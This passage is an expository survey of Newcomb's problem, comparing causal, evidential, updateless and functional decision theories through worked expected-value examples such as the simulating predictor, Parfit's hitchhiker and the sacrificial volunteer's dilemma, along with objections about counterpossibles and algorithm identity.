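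In the standard problem the forecasts vary from person to person, and the chooser may have no idea why they are accurate. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if the chooser knew exactly why her choice and the forecast are correlated, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every explanation she might discover, she should take both even without knowing which is true.

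Ahmed rejects a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the chooser can take a test for a gene that the predictor relies on. Her choice is evidence about the opaque box only until she learns the result. Ahmed sees nothing wrong with one-boxing before the test and two-boxing after it, and says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

Neal replies that under EDT someone in his first lesion story would pay to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. But whether EDT recommends this depends on what paying is evidence of. If only people who follow EDT would pay, and they rarely have the lesion, paying is evidence that she doesn't have it, and EDT recommends paying. If people who pay and then smoke are as likely to have the lesion as other smokers, EDT recommends that she abstain.

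Neal's predictor is a good answer to people who dismiss the problem as impossible, because it produces a real conflict between the rules by ordinary means. His argument for two boxes is less decisive, because it still relies on the premise that the chooser should do now what she would do after learning any of the possible explanations. A committed evidentialist rejects that premise.

### A predictor that simulates the chooser

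Neal doesn't think that statistics could give a predictor near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts and the room she is sitting in in detail. This is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out an exact copy. Neal suspects that even a very good simulation would often get some people wrong.

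He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the chooser would then be conscious and have thoughts just like hers. A chooser who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box.

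Suppose she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is. The table shows how much the real participant receives.

| | She is real, simulation took one | She is real, simulation took both | She is simulated, real one takes one | She is simulated, real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
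| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is better in the last two columns. If she has a credence of one half that she is the simulation, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This calculation does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing gains $1 million if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real, whatever her counterpart does. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, or $989,010 for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. It is larger because EDT also counts her choice as evidence that her counterpart will choose the same way.

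CDT favours one box whenever her credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, not just when it is one half, because a possible gain of a million then outweighs a likely loss of a thousand. Her concern for the real participant matters more. If a simulated chooser wouldn't care at all what the real one gets, only the first two columns matter to her, and CDT recommends two boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has the same thoughts as the real participant and never knows that she isn't her. At even credence, though, she only needs to value the other's money at a little over a thousandth of her own for CDT to recommend one box.

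One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser thinks there is a 50% chance that her decision produces the forecast. Neal accepts that one could reasonably exclude the case for this reason, and says that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible.

The objection seems correct. CDT recommends one box here because the chooser has different beliefs about what she can influence, so the case gives a causalist no reason to take one box when she is sure that the boxes have already been filled. But the case does weaken an argument from intuition. Many people feel most drawn to one box when they imagine an almost infallible predictor, and if such a predictor would have to simulate them, a causalist can explain why they are right. That explanation depends on functionalism. If the simulation were not conscious, the chooser would know that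 she was real, and Neal would treat its forecast like a statistical one and take both boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT), by contrast, can favour one box whether or not the predictor's model is conscious.

### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also keeps CDT and argues for one box, but without simulation. He had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976. Two-boxers often say they end up poor because the predictor rewards irrationality, and Spohn came to find this answer self-pitying.

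His argument distinguishes between an act and the decision that causes it. He introduces it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this, so it seems you can't sincerely form the intention.

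Spohn replies that you can make the decision before midnight, and that really deciding includes resolving not to reconsider. The decision then causes the scanner to detect it and causes you to drink the toxin the next day. Since $10,000 is worth far more to you than avoiding a few hours of sickness, CDT recommends making that decision.

Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. On his account, the agent's decision causes both her act and the prediction. Taking one box has no effect on what is in the opaque box, but deciding to take one does, so she should decide to take one and then do it. He compares this with a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A person who knew this should avoid having the desire, and so should not smoke.

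The difficulty is that the agent in Newcomb's problem seems to decide only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, and that deliberating only reveals this to her. Similarly, most people already have a view on whether there are polar bears in Africa, though they have never considered the question. He admits that this may be a weak part of his account. Neal objects that a person can reconsider a view she has long held and reach the opposite conclusion. If the agent can still do that after the prediction, her final decision cannot have caused the prediction, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

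Spohn's argument therefore works for someone whose decision was final before the predictor examined her. Causalists can accept that, but they deny that this describes an ordinary chooser, who is still thinking in front of the boxes. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model of the problem.

### The tickle defence

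The best-known evidential argument for two boxes relies on the agent's knowledge of her own mind. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a common cause of an act and a bad outcome, such as the smoking lesion, can lead a rational person to act only by changing what she believes or wants. If she already knows her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. Statisticians say that her self-knowledge "screens off" the act from the outcome. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, after the smoker's craving, or "tickle".

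In Newcomb's problem, let T be everything the agent knows about her own beliefs and desires, and suppose that whatever the predictor detected in her influences her choice only through them. Then:

Cr(million | one box and T) = Cr(million | two boxes and T) = q

With the same credence q for both acts, EDT's formula gives the same results as CDT's, so EDT also recommends taking both.

This argument works only if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires very well. It also fails if the common cause affects how she reasons from them, as in Neal's first lesion story. Ahmed himself makes this point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners may deliberate in the same way, and neither can find out what decision this will lead to until she has made it. Each prisoner's decision is then evidence about the other's, even if she knows everything she believed and wanted before deciding.

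Eells answered that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this requires everyone involved to have already worked out the correct decision theory, but people who think carefully about Newcomb's problem have disagreed about it for decades. And if everyone did reason perfectly, they would all make the same choice, which would be trivial to predict.

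Even where the tickle defence succeeds, it doesn't show that EDT recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem as stated. If self-knowledge removes the correlation between the agent's choice and the forecast, the case violates the problem's condition that nothing she knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The defence does show that EDT and CDT agree in many realistic cases that resemble the problem.

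### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, tried a different approach in the 1983 second edition. He proposed that an agent should choose only a ratifiable option. An option is ratifiable if, supposing she has decided on it, carrying it out has at least as high an expected utility as doing something else at the last moment.

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that its forecast depends on what the agent decides, not on any last-minute change. Her supposed decision then fixes her credence that the million is in the box, whichever act follows.

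| Decision she supposes she has made | Credence in the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If an agent supposes that she has decided on one box, she will think that the million is almost certainly there and that taking both would bring $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Taking both still looks better by $1,000 if she supposes that she has decided on both, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option.

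This result depends on the assumption about last-minute changes. If the predictor foresees those too, so that its forecast matches what she finally does, then even after deciding on both boxes she would expect $990,000 from taking one and $11,000 from taking both. One-boxing would then pass the test and two-boxing would fail. Newcomb's problem assumes only that the predictor is good at forecasting choices, which could mean either decisions or final acts.

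One-boxers can also ask why an evidentialist should accept the test. EDT recommends one-boxing because the agent expects $990,000 if she does it, and learning that she could have had $1,000 more doesn't change that expectation. The test holds her credence fixed while comparing the two acts, which is the same comparison CDT makes, and an evidentialist needs some independent reason to make it. The test also recommends no option when none is ratifiable, as in some unstable cases. Spohn notes that Jeffrey changed his mind about these questions several times.

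### Can a causalist hold the past fixed?

Under CDT, an agent holds fixed whatever she cannot influence, which normally includes the past and the laws of nature. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that she can't always hold both fixed if she is confident that the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time together determine everything that happens, including her choices.

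Elga describes two decisions. In both, the agent can raise her hand or not, and her evidence favours a particular deterministic theory, D.

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising her hand endorses D, and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about endorsing what is true and denying what is false. Since she thinks D is probably true, it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.
- **Newcomb on the past.** Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She would greatly like H to be true, and would slightly prefer to keep her hand down. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so whether or not H is true, she does better by keeping her hand down. This is the dominance argument for two boxes, with H in place of the million.

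Elga proves that no theory can give both of these answers if it ranks acts by their expected value on the supposition that the agent performs them. Such theories include EDT and the versions of CDT proposed by Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

Write Crᴿ for the agent's credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and Crᴺ for her credences on the supposition that she doesn't. If she raises it and D is true, H must be true as well, so Crᴿ(D) can't be higher than Crᴿ(H). If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false, so Crᴺ(H) can't be higher than Crᴺ(not D). And if a theory always tells her to keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past, however much she wants H, then Crᴿ(H) can't be higher than Crᴺ(H). Otherwise raising her hand would be better when the stakes were high enough. Together these give:

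Crᴿ(D) ≤ Crᴿ(H) ≤ Crᴺ(H) ≤ Crᴺ(not D)

In Betting on the laws, endorsing D is worth Crᴿ(D) and denying it is worth Crᴺ(not D). So endorsing D never has the higher value, even if the agent is almost certain that D is true.

A causalist can escape by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary with the act. Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.9 on either supposition, H is worth $1,000,000 to her, and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. Raising her hand is then worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she should raise it, and the causalist has to give up the dominance argument in this case. The causalist could instead hold the past fixed and let the laws vary, but then can't recommend betting on a theory that one believes. Some philosophers reply that one or both of the cases are not genuine decisions. Others look for a theory outside the family Elga considers,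 such as one in which what the agent holds fixed depends on the decision she faces. Elga thinks each reply is viable but has difficulties, and he wishes that he "did not have to choose" among them.

His proof is a serious problem for the simple rule of holding fixed everything one can't influence, but it doesn't show that a causalist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. H is a peculiar thing to want, because it concerns what the exact state of the whole world in 1900 entails about a single movement of her hand. A causalist can let such facts vary with her choice and still hold fixed whether there is a million dollars in a box in front of her. But she needs a reason for treating the two differently, because the fact that something is in the past no longer justifies holding it fixed.

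## How do updateless and functional decision theory choose?

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT holds the prediction fixed when she compares her options, because nothing she does now can influence it. Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) treat the prediction as varying with their choice, because the predictor was forecasting the same reasoning they are now going through. Neither rule requires them to believe that they can influence the past. A follower of UDT evaluates whole policies using the credences she had before she observed anything. A follower of FDT evaluates the possible outputs of the function she uses to decide, and counts the results of each output wherever someone or something computes or models that function.

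Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of artificial intelligence, set out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) contrasts FDT with the older rules: EDT favours the act that would be the best news, CDT favours the act with the best effects, and FDT favours the output of one's decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of the algorithm.

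### From acts to policies

Write π for a policy and π(x) for the act it assigns to observation x. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who observes x first updates her credences on x and then looks for the best act. Under UDT she skips the update. She uses Cr₀, her credences before any observation, to work out an expected utility for each policy:

EU(π) = Cr₀(O₁ given π) × U(O₁) + Cr₀(O₂ given π) × U(O₂) + …

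Here Cr₀(O₁ given π) is her prior credence in outcome O₁ on the supposition that she follows π. She finds the policy π* with the highest expected utility, and if she then observes x, she performs π*(x). Abram Demski, who has defended UDT, summarized this rule as "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior" in a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

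MacAskill worried that a rule like this would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose you thought you would prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado still looks better by your earlier credences. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you find out. Say your prior credence that you would prefer avocado was 0.7, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. "Always avocado" then has an expected utility of 0.7 and "always hummus" 0.3, but "whichever I turn out to prefer" has an expected utility of 1. The last policy is therefore the best, and following it means taking the hummus.

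UDT agrees with updating in all ordinary cases of this kind. Suppose that what the agent would do after one observation affects neither the chance that she makes it nor what happens if she makes a different one. The expected utility of a policy then splits into one term for each observation:

EU(π) = Cr₀(x₁) × EU(π(x₁) | x₁) + Cr₀(x₂) × EU(π(x₂) | x₂) + …

The act for x₁ appears only in the first term, so she can choose it by asking what would be best given x₁, as an updating agent does. This method can fail if a predictor forecasts how she would respond to x₁ and uses that forecast to decide whether she will observe x₁. Cr₀(x₁) then depends on π(x₁), and the best policy may include an act that looks wasteful once she has observed x₁.

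An agent needs a prior to apply the formula, and a problem described from partway through may not supply one. Demski answers that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it, and that this "construction" fixes the probabilities. The agent also has to know what would happen if she followed each policy. A single-player decision tree contains this information, and Demski considers UDT perfectly clear in that case. He grants that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic.

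A causalist can accept the whole calculation and agree that π* is the best policy to have, but deny that this makes π*(x) the right act once x has happened. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. A contributor to the discussion around *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) concludes that the two kinds of theory are compatible because they answer different questions. But a follower of UDT performs π*(x) as well as endorsing π* as a policy, and in some cases a follower of CDT would act differently.

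### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. More than one physical system can compute the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have different designs and no contact with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute.

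In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. Mere correlation doesn't qualify. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

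The predictor in Newcomb's problem has some model of the agent, which might be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. If the model is accurate, the predictor has in effect worked out what the agent's decision function returns, so the prediction and the act both depend on that function. An imperfect model weakens the prediction's dependence on the function but doesn't remove it.

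In do-notation, a follower of CDT who has observed x chooses the act a with the highest value of

E(U | do(A = a), X = x)

where A is her act and X is her observation. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, she chooses the act a with the highest value of

E(U | do(F(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for her credences and G for a graph of what depends on what in her model of the world. The variable F(P, G, x) in that model represents the output of her own decision function given P, G and x. The arrows in G can stand for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. To evaluate an act, she sets F to that act, follows the arrows to everything that depends on F, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

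A follower of CDT intervenes on a physical event, the movement of her body, whereas a follower of FDT intervenes on the output of a function. When a follower of CDT observes x, she conditions on it, so she considers only situations in which x is true. A follower of FDT uses x to choose which variable to set, and she may then have to consider situations in which she would never have observed x.

A function can have a variable for its own output without being circular, because the agent doesn't need to know the output in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem, which shows how to construct a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

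### Newcomb's problem under the three rules

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. For a follower of FDT, the prediction varies with her function's output, so her probability of getting the million is 0.99 if she sets the output to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes". A follower of EDT uses the same probabilities, so she gets the same expected values.

| Rule | Probability of the million if she takes one box | Probability if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
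|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, if she expects to take both | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A follower of FDT can foresee that she will take one box, so she is already 99% sure that the million is there. She still leaves the extra $1,000. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her decision function returns a different answer, and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left out the million. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her decision while holding a competent forecast of it fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she doesn't imagine a signal travelling back in time.

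EDT and FDT give the same figures here for different reasons, but they recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't compute or model anyone's decision function, so setting the function's output to "smoke" doesn't change the probability of cancer, and a follower of FDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the example "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

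Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. Yudkowsky questioned this pairing in 2010 with a thought experiment about promises that the agent cannot break. A follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made its forecast, because this would help cause the million to be there. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would do nothing to prevent cancer. So even under CDT, she has reason to treat a predictor differently from a lesion. But that reason depends on what she can influence before the forecast, so she can still say that an agent who never bound herself should take both boxes.

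### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT gives a different answer from both of the older rules in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't force her to pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying about what she will do. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she has arrived safely, should she pay?

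Under CDT she shouldn't pay, because paying would cost $1,000 and have no effect on a rescue that is already over. Under EDT she shouldn't pay either. She already knows that she is in the city, so paying would be no further evidence that the driver rescued her. A clever follower of either rule can work this out while she is still in the desert. She then can't honestly say that she will pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave her there.

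Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision function for the observation "I am in the city". The driver's offer depends on a forecast of that output, so what happens in the desert varies with it:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

| Rule, applied in the city | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | $0 |
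| EDT | −$1,000 | $0 |
| FDT | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

UDT gives the same figures as FDT for the policies "pay if rescued" and "refuse if rescued". Paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are only just over 50.03% accurate.

A follower of FDT in the city knows that she is alive, but her calculation still includes the possibility of dying in the desert because she doesn't condition on having been rescued. A critic will object that she is paying to avoid something she knows has not happened. She will answer that the driver rescued her because she is someone who decides in this way.

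Both sides agree that commitment would be valuable in the desert. A follower of CDT would pay a lot for a device that forced her to hand over the money, since it would raise her expected result from −$990,000 to −$10,990. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to perform the act as though one had committed to it. This view somewhat resembles David Gauthier's earlier work on assurances and threats. Causalists deny that the conclusion follows, because the device would have caused the rescue, while handing over the money in the city causes only a loss.

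Many people share the intuition that she should pay, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to the decision rules. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, a follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million, and many philosophers who would pay the driver find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing may explain the difference, because Newcomb's problem focuses people on the money left in a box and the hitchhiker story focuses them on dying in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life, and an agent who cared about that could pay under CDT as well. The case therefore isolates the decision rules only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except her money and her survival. FDT also gives answers that are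 much harder to accept, such as choosing a box with a live bomb in it.

### Choosing an act or a policy within FDT

The formula above picks an act for the observation the agent has made. Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version that picks a policy. In this form the observation is no longer an input to the function. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E(U | do(F(P, G) = π))

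and then does whatever π assigns to what she has observed. They mention this version only in notes, because it gives the same results in every case they discuss. As far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, constructs a problem of this kind. A thousand identical agents can't communicate, and each can either do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one of them volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, while the volunteers get nothing. If the agents are deterministic and all observe the same things, either they all volunteer and lose a dollar each, or nobody does. They should all do nothing.

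Now give each agent a number from 1 to 1,000 and tell her what it is. An agent who doesn't yet know her number can evaluate the policy "volunteer only if your number is 1":

0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × (−$1) = $998,999.999

Under the policy form of FDT, the agents adopt a policy like this and nearly all of them become rich. loops is less sure about the act form but thinks it would give the same answer as CDT, that nobody should volunteer. Each agent sees a different number, so each sets a different variable and treats the other 999 decisions as independent of hers. The simpler versions of UDT have the same problem, and evaluating whole policies solves it there too.

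The policy form is also incomplete, because it doesn't determine which agent should volunteer. "Volunteer only if your number is 2" is exactly as good as the policy for number 1, and so are 998 others. The agents coordinate only if they all break this tie the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how. The agent with the chosen number also knows that she will lose a dollar and gain nothing. As loops points out, someone who already knew her number wouldn't want to commit to FDT if the tie-break made her the volunteer.

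### Policy-based causal decision theory

A decision rule can also choose policies while still relying on causal dependence. Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes one such rule, policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett had artificial agents in mind, because others may copy them or read their source code, but intends the principles to apply to people too.

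In Barnett's view, CDT is right about what dependence is but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations of the agent. The remedy is for the agent to evaluate her policy instead of her act. Consider a causal graph for Newcomb's problem with arrows from the agent's policy to both the prediction and the act, where every arrow represents ordinary causation. Intervening on the act doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better. Intervening on the policy changes both the prediction and the act. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $11,000.

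Barnett's rule also says that at certain times the agent must not condition on what she has seen. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive but thinks that predictors cannot get their proper weight without it, and regards it as a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does. If the hitchhiker conditioned on being in the city, she would refuse to pay, and the driver would foresee it.

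The harder question is when the agent acquires her policy. If she had it before the predictor examined her, it could have caused the prediction, but a causalist will say it is now too late to choose it. If she forms it in front of the boxes, it can't have caused a prediction that came earlier. Spohn's argument for one-boxing has the same problem with the timing of decisions. Barnett's rule requires the agent to evaluate her policy as though she were choosing it before the predictor examined her, even though she is deliberating afterward.

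Barnett's approach has the advantage that an agent can learn the relevant graph by ordinary causal methods. But FDT covers cases that a causal graph may miss. For example, two agents in distant galaxies might independently arrive at the same decision function, with no causal route between their policies. Under FDT, each would still treat the other's choice as varying with her own.

### What if a computation had a different output?

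To get these results, a follower of FDT has to suppose that a function returns something it doesn't return. If her decision function returns "one box", then to evaluate taking both boxes she has to ask what would happen if the same function, given the same input, returned "both boxes". A function has its outputs by logical necessity, so this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals makes them all trivially true. She could not use them to choose, because it would be true both that she would get $1,000 if her function returned "both boxes" and that she would get $1,001,000 if it did.

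Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has found an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They wanted to define an operator that shows how an agent's credences should change on the supposition that any given logical sentence is true, but they didn't know how, so their formula takes the graph G as an input. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) likewise says that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

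An agent can coherently ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she really uses. For the forecast to change, she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it had the other one's output, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at thinking about how others would have predicted them. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, because a mathematician drops the supposition once she has a proof that the conjecture is true, while an agent who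 follows FDT has to keep comparing two outputs even when she is almost certain which one her function returns.

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* identifies the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as one of FDT's main challenges. A logic for them would not be enough. The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* notes that logicians can already model what follows from an impossible supposition, but that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what when something changes. MacAskill suggests that if one sum had a different answer, the rest of mathematics would presumably be different too, and so would the laws of nature, which rely on it. The nearest such world might have no atoms. FDT requires a world in which one output is different, the forecast changes to match, and the boxes and the money are otherwise the same.

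jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, thinks that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist. The argument concerns Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs. A "computational logical counterfactual" in jessicata's sense supposes that a particular machine returned a certain output on a certain input when in fact it didn't. Standard theories of arithmetic can prove the true output of any machine that finishes its calculation. Adding a false output to such a theory produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. To suppose the false output coherently, one would have to give up some part of the theory, and the machine's definition doesn't indicate which part.

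jessicata first argues more cautiously that the problem is difficult, impossible or badly posed, and that it is a philosophical problem, not just a technical one. The stronger conclusion is that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. The target is Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, and UDT is explicitly outside its scope.

Even the weaker conclusion affects how much the worked examples prove. The $990,000 figure for one-boxing comes from a graph with an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares drew that arrow because it seemed obvious that an accurate model of the agent depends on her function. The arrow may well be right, but they have no general method for deriving it, and they can't use their formula to show that a causalist who leaves it out is making a mistake.

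MIRI quotes a sympathetic correspondent who reads FDT as a way of properly stating problems with accurate predictors. The agent chooses between outputs of her algorithm rather than between acts, and standard methods can then find the answer. This reading makes FDT easier to apply, because whoever describes the problem specifies what depends on the algorithm's output. But it also makes the disagreement with CDT one about how to describe the problem, which the formula can't resolve.

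### When do two processes compute the same function?

MacAskill has a further objection that would remain even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles. He thinks there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It might work out the sum and then reverse the sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or people in that country might write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, in which case it runs the same algorithm in another notation. Nothing about the calculator's internal workings makes one description correct rather than the other.

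If he is right, one can equally well interpret the predictor's simulation as running the agent's algorithm or a different one. Under FDT, she should take one box on the first interpretation and both on the second. Philosophers have proposed accounts of when a physical process performs a given computation, but MacAskill notes that most of these accounts allow one process to perform many computations at once. Part of the US economy might then happen to compute the agent's decision function, and she would have to include changes in the economy when she compared one box with two.

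This objection is strongest for systems with very different structures. When a predictor has deliberately built a detailed copy of someone, most people would say the copy runs her decision function, and an interpretation on which it runs a different function seems contrived. But FDT needs a principle that excludes contrived interpretations, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one.

Many predictors wouldn't model the agent. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. Neal's statistical predictor is similar. Such a forecast correlates with the agent's choice much as the lesion does with smoking, so under FDT she should apparently take both boxes. Demski suggests that a supporter of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the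 predictor works.

He also thinks it implausible that a tiny physical change, which turned a mere correlation into a crude model of the agent, should suddenly alter what she ought to do. CDT has comparable thresholds. A small increase in the agent's credence that she can influence the box may be enough to switch its recommendation from two boxes to one. A follower of FDT could handle borderline predictors in the same way, by averaging over the possible graphs. Let s be her credence that a 99% accurate forecast depends on her decision function, and suppose it otherwise only correlates with her choice. One-boxing gains $979,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so its advantage is:

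979,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 980,000s − 1,000

She should take one box if s is greater than about 1 in 980. The expected values now change gradually, and she would take one box with many predictors whose methods she didn't know. But this doesn't help with the calculators, because if there is no fact about whether the forecast depends on her function, s isn't a credence in anything.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski partly concedes the criticism. He understood FDT as an umbrella term for several related theories, vague in part by design, and recommends UDT as the more concrete example. He adds that rival rules also have trouble with agents that are computer programs. EDT, for instance, has serious problems if an agent can prove too much about her own actions, because it then requires her to condition on acts she knows she won't perform.

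Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT also considers something impossible when she compares two acts, because a deterministic agent can perform only one. If she faces a perfect predictor, she even imagines it making a mistake. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) says of a deterministic robot that its doing otherwise is "not just contingently false, but logically impossible". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that neither rule has an advantage here.

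The two impossibilities differ in whether they can be described consistently. A physical robot could malfunction and turn left where its program directs it to turn right. A full description of that event need not contradict logic or arithmetic, even if the event breaks the laws of nature or requires a different past. Elga's cases show that a causalist has trouble choosing between broken laws and a different past, but either choice gives her a consistent situation to evaluate. There is no consistent description of the program itself returning "left" on an input for which it returns "right".

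## Do policy-based rules require plainly bad acts?

In some cases, FDT or UDT requires an agent to take the worse option even though she knows exactly what each option will bring. Both rules still count possibilities that she has learned didn't happen, and these can outweigh her actual situation. Under CDT and EDT, she ignores those possibilities and takes the better option. Since EDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem, these cases are evidence against policy-based rules, not against one-boxing in general.

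Several of the examples come from *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his objections to explain why academic philosophers were unpersuaded. He calls some of FDT's recommendations "insane" but admits that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

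### When both boxes are transparent

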